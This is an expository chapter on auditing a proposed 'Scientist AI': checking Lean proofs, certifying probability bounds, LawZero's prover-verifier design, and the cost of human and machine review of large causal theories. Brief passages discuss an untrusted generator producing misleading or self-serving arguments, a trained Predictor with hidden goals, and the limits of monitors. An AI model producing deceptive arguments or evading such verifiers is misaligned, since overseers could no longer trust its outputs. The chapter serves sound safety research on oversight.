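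Errors outside the kernel can also be misleading. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical short proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in Lean's code for extracting pieces of text, which is outside the kernel.

Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four additional kernels that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that the underlying set theory is. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The compiler used for con-leche could still have a bug, so the developers also have a version in another language, Rust.

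As proofs grow, a checker small enough to read may still need more computing power than an outside auditor has. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels will not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

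### What an auditor could certify about a probability

Some of the Scientist AI's reasoning could have certificates of this kind. The simplest case is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. If engineers log the priors and likelihood ratios of the outbreak theories, a short program can redo the calculation in exact fractions and confirm that the posterior for the water theory is 12/17, or about 0.71. The program should also compare the log with the original list of notes, because omitting the third note would raise the posterior to 0.75. A kernel could prove that these ratios give 12/17, but it could also prove the corresponding result for any other ratios.

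For theories written as code, a checker can also recompute the likelihoods. This is easy when the program gives a direct answer, as the number-concept programs did. When the program contains unknown quantities, the checker may not be able to compute the exact likelihood, and the next best option is to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on it.

Suppose a street has four cases and the water theory uses a Poisson distribution. The average number of cases per street, r, is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 5. For a given r, the probability of four cases is e⁻ʳ r⁴/24. An auditor can divide the range of r into intervals and find the lowest and highest probability of four cases in each.

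| Range of r | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | 0.168 | 0.189 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 0.189 | 0.195 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| 4.5 to 5 | 0.175 | 0.190 |

Each interval has probability one quarter, so averaging the columns puts the likelihood between 0.180 and 0.193. The exact value is 0.187. If the food theory has a likelihood of 0.10 and the same prior, the posterior for the water theory is between 0.180/0.280 and 0.193/0.293, or 0.64 and 0.66. The table is a certificate because a simple program can confirm that the intervals cover the whole range and that each bound is correct.

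Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, automated this approach for *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices and weight the outcomes by how well they fit the data. Their tool, GuBPI, runs a program on intervals of random numbers instead of single values. They proved that the true posterior always lies between the tool's bounds, and in experiments they used the bounds to detect wrong answers from ordinary random-sampling methods. But the method scales poorly. If a theory has thirty unknown quantities and an auditor divides each into ten intervals, there are 10³⁰ combinations to check. Better ways of dividing the space help, but the bounds for a large theory may still be too wide to be useful.

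*Stochastic bounds* are cheaper and hold with high probability instead of certainty. Some sampling methods give a random estimate Ẑ of a likelihood Z that is never negative and is correct on average. Such an estimate can easily be far too low, but it is rarely far too high, because for any a > 1

P(Ẑ ≥ aZ) ≤ 1/a

In the earlier valve theory example, the network gave the five patients' addresses a likelihood 1,024 times too low. Suppose the auditor cannot do the hydraulic calculation exactly and instead runs such a sampler, which estimates a likelihood 1,024 times the network's figure. If the network were right, the chance of an estimate that high would be at most 1 in 1,024. The auditor has to choose the random numbers, because a developer could try a thousand sets and report only the most favorable result.

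Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) added an upper bound in *Sandwiching the Marginal Likelihood Using Bidirectional Monte Carlo*. One sampler moves gradually from the prior to the posterior and gives an estimate of Z that is rarely far too high. A second starts from an exact posterior sample and moves back to the prior, giving an estimate of 1/Z that is also rarely far too high, so the value of Z it implies is rarely far too low. Each bound has less than a 5% chance of being violated by more than 3 nats.

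Normally nobody has an exact draw from the posterior. But if someone draws parameters from the prior and simulates data from them, those parameters are an exact draw from the posterior given that data. The two-sided method therefore works on simulated outbreaks, where it can measure how far off the network's likelihoods are. For a real outbreak, generally only the lower bound is available.

### Why the case note has no certificate

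None of these methods can certify that the first case note has a probability of 0.04 if the water was contaminated, because they all need a program or formula that defines the right answer, and no such definition exists for a doctor's free text.

Someone could write one, using assumptions such as the share of patients with stomach cramps who mention tap water and the chance that a doctor writes the detail down. A kernel could then check that 0.04 follows from these assumptions, but no proof can establish the assumptions themselves, because they are claims about people. Records of past outbreaks could support them, and the auditor would then have a statistical estimate with a margin of error. The assumptions have the same role as the borrowed results in the Lebrun–Salamon proof, except that the geometers could prove theirs.

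A certificate could also show that a particular network returned 0.04 when it received the note. An auditor with the network's weights could check this by running it again. Rerunning the network would catch a developer who had altered the log, but it would not reveal an error in the network's original answer, because the network would produce the same error again.

Listing assumptions the way Lean lists axioms would still help. Next to each conclusion, a system could print every number that came from the network and nobody had derived or measured. For the 0.71, the list would contain the three likelihood ratios. The health officer would then know which figures depend on unexplained judgement, though not whether they were right.

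### LawZero's prover and verifier

In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues place the Scientist AI in the tradition of separating powerful, untrusted provers from "limited but trustworthy verifiers". The generator is the prover and the estimator is the verifier. They say the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Bengio and colleagues also write that, in the later design, the Predictor acts as a verifier for each of the Explainer's statements.

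The comparison holds in that developers can let the generator be creative without first making it trustworthy, just as mathematicians can accept a proof from an unreliable AI. But the reasons for trusting a kernel don't apply to LawZero's estimator. A kernel is small enough to inspect, and if it works properly it rejects every invalid proof. The estimator is limited in what it can do, because it only returns probabilities and is designed to have no goals, but it is a large trained network, and nobody can read it to find out whether it will accept a bad argument.

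Fornasiere and colleagues also cite the theory of proof systems, which shows that a verifier with little computing power can learn a great deal from a prover it does not trust. A theorem limits the verifier's mistakes whatever the prover does. If a false claim survives each round of random questions with probability at most one half, the chance that it survives twenty rounds is below one in a million. Repetition doesn't help in the same way with the Predictor, which has no memory and gives the same answer to the same question. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument also excludes deliberately misleading queries, which a kernel has to withstand.

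LawZero therefore bases its trust in the estimator on how developers train it. The network starts from random parameters rather than an existing language model, so it should have no coherent goals at first. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning developers never reward the network, or choose between versions of it, based on what its predictions cause in the world. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on the results of its predictions.

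A prediction can also influence the event it concerns. A forecast that the town will run short of bottled water might start a rush to buy it. To keep the network from learning to steer events this way, Fornasiere and colleagues would train it on questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how probable would the event be?" They acknowledge that answering such questions accurately is still an open problem.

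Bengio and colleagues then argue that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, since causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They group Predictors by their level of training error and prove the bound

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any error level before training has favoured any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both quantities to be small but does not measure either, and the theorem assumes C is limited.

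Auditors can verify part of this by reading the training code and logs to confirm that nobody rewarded the network for the effects of its predictions. This would be useful evidence against hidden goals, but it wouldn't show whether the estimator is accurate. For now, evidence on accuracy has to come from the statistical tests described earlier.

A small checker could still do some of the estimator's work. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Explainer could sketch a proof to help the Predictor judge a mathematical conjecture. If an AI can expand that sketch into a full Lean proof, Lean's kernel can check it and settle the question without the Predictor's estimate. Ordinary code can also compute the sums and any likelihood that a program defines.

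## Human review of thousands of interacting statements

Even if every score in the Scientist AI's theory of the outbreak is sound, the health officer still has to understand how the theory leads to the answer. Two theories and three case notes fit on an index card, but a theory that covered the pipes, the market, the laboratory results and the patients' habits could contain thousands of statements.

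### Five thousand statements

The table shows how long one person would need to review a theory of 5,000 statements, at one minute per item and 2,000 working hours a year. Each statement is either true or false and has three direct causes.

| What the reviewer checks | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5,000 | 83 hours |
| Links from a direct cause to its effect | 15,000 | 250 hours |
| Probabilities | 40,000 | 667 hours |
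| Pairs of statements | 12,497,500 | 104 years |
| Groups of three statements | 20.8 billion | 174,000 years |

A set of 5,000 statements has about 12.5 million pairs, and any pair could be contradictory. A causal model makes the work manageable because the reviewer can concentrate on each statement's direct causes. Checking the causal links takes about six weeks of full-time work. Checking the probabilities takes longer, because a statement with three yes-or-no causes needs a separate probability for each of the eight combinations of those causes.

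But a reviewer who reads only the links accepts the missing ones without checking them. Each missing link is a claim that neither of two statements directly causes the other, and this theory contains about 12.48 million such claims. An engineer who knows the waterworks would notice some important omissions without going through the pairs, but would miss any that didn't come to mind.

Checking each link doesn't settle how the whole theory behaves either. Suppose that a conclusion depends on twenty steps, each with a 0.95 probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are right is

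0.95²⁰ = 0.36

In a chain of twenty steps that each have a 0.05 probability of error, the probability that every step is correct is 0.95 if the errors always occur together. It is zero if no two errors ever occur together, because the twenty error probabilities add up to 1. If the errors are independent, each step would have to be about 99.7% reliable for the whole chain to have a 0.95 probability of being correct.

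Most conclusions would also depend on many chains at once. With three causes per statement, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes that lead ten steps back from a conclusion, and many of them pass through the same statements. Some routes counteract others. For example, heavy rain might wash sewage into the reservoir and also dilute the sewage. The officer could agree with both links and still not know whether rain makes illness more likely, because somebody has to calculate that from the size of the effect along every route.

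### A readable network with an intractable calculation

Medical researchers ran into this problem with a model that contained no neural network. The Quick Medical Reference network, or QMR-DT, covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, explain how it works. Each link gives the probability q that a disease would cause a finding by itself. The probability that a patient does not have the finding is

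P(finding absent | diseases) = (1 − q₀) × Π (1 − qⱼ)

The product runs over the patient's diseases, and q₀ allows for causes outside the model. Suppose one disease causes a cough with probability 0.8, another does so with probability 0.5, and q₀ is 0.01. A patient with both diseases has no cough with probability 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.099, so the probability of a cough is about 0.90. A doctor could check any of these numbers against experience.

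Diagnosis goes in the opposite direction, from findings to diseases, and is much harder. Absent findings are easy to handle, because the probability of each is a product with a separate factor for each disease. The probability of a present finding is 1 minus such a product, which can't be split into a factor for each disease. With n findings present, multiplying these expressions together and expanding the result can give 2ⁿ terms. That is 1,024 terms for ten findings and about 69 billion for 36.

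Jaakkola and Jordan used 48 difficult cases from clinical conferences, with a median of 36 findings present. Only four cases had 20 or fewer findings present, which was about the limit for an exact calculation. They estimated that the best exact algorithm would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more findings in the same time.

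Jaakkola and Jordan therefore developed an approximation that replaces some of the brackets with simpler expressions. In the four cases with exact answers, a doctor would have had to read only the top 23 diseases on the approximate list to find the 20 most probable. The other 44 cases had no exact answers. Two long runs of an older sampling method disagreed about many of the probabilities. Both runs gave a likelihood approximately within Jaakkola and Jordan's upper and lower bounds in only 24 of the 48 cases.

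Every number in QMR-DT has a stated meaning, yet no doctor could work out what 36 findings imply together. An auditor of such a model still has an advantage over an auditor of the Scientist AI, because explicit formulas define the right answer and make guaranteed bounds on it possible. A neural network might do the calculation faster and more accurately, but its answers would lack those bounds.

### How much work the labels do

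The QMR-DT network is readable largely because experts named its parts. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that such names give a false impression of understanding. His example is a small causal model associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the model, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

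The calculations do not use the words "rain" or "sprinkler". If someone replaced them with random strings, the model would give the same results, and the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth defines interpreting a model as working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A node labeled "tree" might not reliably represent trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as working out what a neuron in a neural network represents. He even suggests that we are lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least nobody assumes that their parts have known meanings.

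Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but found the title too strong. He argued that a probabilistic program that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters can reasonably be called more interpretable than a neural network that needs 5,000, but that people can understand neither if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. He proposed the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

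Other participants defended explicit models because a large probabilistic network combines its parts by a known inference algorithm, whereas a neural network can perform almost any computation. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some enormous causal model, that would be major progress, even if the model remained obscure. Researchers using an explicit model know from the start that it performs this kind of inference. Another reply accepted part of this argument but noted that both kinds of network are circuits that limit which parts can interact directly.

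One participant cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as large models that people can understand. Perhaps no single person understands all of GLEAMviz, but people designed it and can learn to modify it. A sceptic replied that a system that learned about the whole world would need to represent everything from the usual colour of tires to the intuitions of a great physicist. Such a system might be a billion times as complicated as the small models that researchers had built automatically, and nobody knows how to label all of its parts accurately in English.

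The examples are convincing evidence that size alone doesn't make a model incomprehensible. But engineers divided those programs into modules, decided what each module should do, and could test each one separately. A learned theory of 5,000 statements has modules only if its training or its designers produce them.

Wentworth's argument applies only partly to the Scientist AI, because its Predictor takes the words as input. Replacing "a main burst on Sunday" with a random string should therefore change the answer, although the words' meaning for the network might still differ from their ordinary meaning. Byrnes's point about numbers also applies to labelled parts. A person can understand five labelled statements at a glance, but with 5,000 they would still have to follow all the links and routes between them, even if every label were accurate.

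### Experiments with readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In the study, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model was a formula with two inputs, which added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Another version had eight inputs. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

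People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing the formula. On average, people's adjustments made the model's predictions less accurate.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so it priced the apartment far too high.

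| Experiment | People | Setting | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

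Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, since a single sentence about the bathrooms removed the disadvantage. For the outbreak, this suggests that the officer should write down a probability before looking at the system's, and that software should flag unusual patients.

These participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50, and the harm might be smaller for professional auditors. The design of the experiment also suggests that transparency can help. The researchers could see the model's large coefficient for bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would fool it. An auditor with time to study a theory and devise tests is in much the same position. The results are a warning for people who have to decide with the explanation in front of them.

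Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, examined which features of an explanation make it hard to use. They invented rules about which food and medicine suit various aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, dairy or vegetables suited an alien if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy, or if it was calm. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question.

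People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line of rules, and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. They were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when its meaning was written out inside the rules. The number of concepts had little effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, also found that harder explanations slowed people down more than they reduced accuracy.

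This is encouraging for short explanations, but the sets of rules had at most ten lines and five new concepts. If each concept still took six seconds and an answer depended on 500 of them, each question would take 50 minutes, and a reviewer in a hurry would probably start to make mistakes.

The hardest type of question was whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer it than to work out a recommendation themselves, and their odds of answering correctly were four to five times lower. Before editing a theory, an auditor has to answer this type of question to know how the system should respond.

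### Errors that reviewers miss

Scientists use peer review to check each other's long arguments, and researchers have tested it by planting errors. In one experiment, the *British Medical Journal* asked 607 of its reviewers to assess three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of about 2.6 to 3 for the individual papers, each with more than 400 reviewers. In studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*.

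At that rate, a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a given error. If all errors were equally hard to notice and reviewers worked independently, it would take nine reviewers to have a 95% chance of catching one:

1 − 0.71⁹ = 0.95

In practice more would be needed, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. If 1% of the 15,000 links in the large theory were wrong, a single reviewer with this detection rate would find about 43 of the 150 errors. A link is much simpler than a clinical trial, so the real detection rate could be higher, but the reviewer would also have to stay attentive for six weeks.

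*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training them through workshops, mentoring and feedback did not improve the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials. In the one trial that recorded review time, reviews took almost two hours with or without training.

Giving reviewers specific questions seems to work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a 2019 test of an online checklist on 119 reports of clinical trials. With the checklist, novices correctly judged whether the reporting was adequate in an average of 6.39 of nine areas, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The checklist covered missing information and changes to the main outcome, which are easier to specify in advance than mistakes in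 reasoning. A checklist for a causal link might ask whether the cause came first, which records support the probability, and what else could produce the same effect.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, where judgements have no agreed answer. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion. After talking through their disagreements in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgements in which they had strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. An audit team could use the same procedure, with each member recording a judgement before the discussion begins. The discussion would help to identify misreadings, though the whole team could still be wrong.

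### Reviewing only part of a theory

An auditor can check one answer without understanding the whole theory. If the officer asks about a single household, the auditor can start from that answer and work backwards through its causes. With three causes per statement and no overlaps, going back four steps means reading 120 statements, which takes about two hours. Going back seven steps means reading 3,279, so the auditor has to limit how far back to go.

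One way to decide where is to estimate how much each statement could change the answer. In the earlier example, the household's risk was 0.35 if a main had burst and 0.15 if it had not, so the burst could change the risk by at most 0.20. In a chain of three such links, the largest possible change is 0.2³, or 0.008, but 27 statements lie three steps back, and if all their effects pointed the same way and added up, they could move the answer by about 0.22. The estimates also use the model's own probabilities, so a statement that the model wrongly treats as unimportant would be among the first the auditor skipped.

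The 2026 design of the Scientist AI would produce short traces, since it draws a small set of statements for each question. A person could read such a trace and question the system about the details. But a thousand answers with 20 statements each would contain 20,000 statements. Two answers might rest on incompatible accounts of the same burst main, and people who each read only one trace would not notice, so automated coherence tests should be used to compare answers.

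*Summaries* are another way to reduce the reading. If each first-level summary covers ten statements and each higher-level summary covers ten summaries, 5,000 statements need 500 summaries at the first level, 50 at the second and 5 at the top. The officer can get from the top to any original statement by reading 35 items. People would still have to check all 555 summaries against the items they cover, which would take about 93 hours at one minute per covered item.

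Lage and colleagues found that naming new concepts made people slower, which suggests caution about summaries. But their participants needed every concept to answer, whereas a good summary lets the reader skip most of the detail. How well a summary works depends on whether the theory divides into modules. A summary might state that the pipes affect illness only through the amount of bacteria at each tap. An auditor can test this by holding the bacteria counts fixed, changing facts about the pipes, and asking the system for the risk of illness again. If the risk changes, the summary has left out a connection.

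*Sampling* can estimate how common errors are without a full review, as it can for scores. If 300 random links contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1%, or 150 wrong links, assuming the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 29% of errors, as the peer reviewers did, the limit rises to about 3.5%, or 520 links. Someone should therefore plant known errors in the sample to measure the detection rate. Even with perfect reviewers, a random sample is unlikely to include the one link an important answer depends on, so sampling should supplement the backward search from that answer.

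### Machine reviewers

An AI reviewer would not tire after six weeks and could compare pairs of statements that no person will read, but its judgement would be hard to assess.

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure this for research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are very capable at other work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

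With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion.

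Some parts of checking a theory have more definite answers than choosing between research proposals does. For example, an AI could probably become very good at noticing that two statements give different dates for the same burst. But deciding whether a theory has overlooked a plausible cause is closer to the judgements in TASTE.

The standard of comparison is also a problem, because a score on TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would lead to better research. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals in *SoundnessBench*. They used the soundness scores that conference reviewers had given the original papers and audited the proposals against those papers. If conference reviewers miss as many errors as the medical reviewers did, a model could match their scores closely and still miss most of the errors.

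A machine reviewer is also opaque. If it approves a link between the burst main and the illness, the officer has a second unexplained judgment in addition to the Predictor's. The two models may share training data and make the same mistakes, as the language-model judges did in the studies by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues. A third model that reviewed the second would have the same drawback.

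False alarms limit how much of the review people can delegate to a machine. If it compared all 12.5 million pairs of statements and wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to examine 125,000 false alarms. At a minute each, this would take more than 2,000 hours, or over a year of full-time work for one person.

The safest arrangement is to have the machine reviewer report problems that others can confirm. It might report that the probabilities of three mutually exclusive causes add up to 1.5, which a short program can check, or that a statement contradicts the waterworks map, which the officer can look up. People then have to trust the reviewer only when it reports no problem. To test how far they can, an auditor should plant errors among the statements and count how many the reviewer finds, although this covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.
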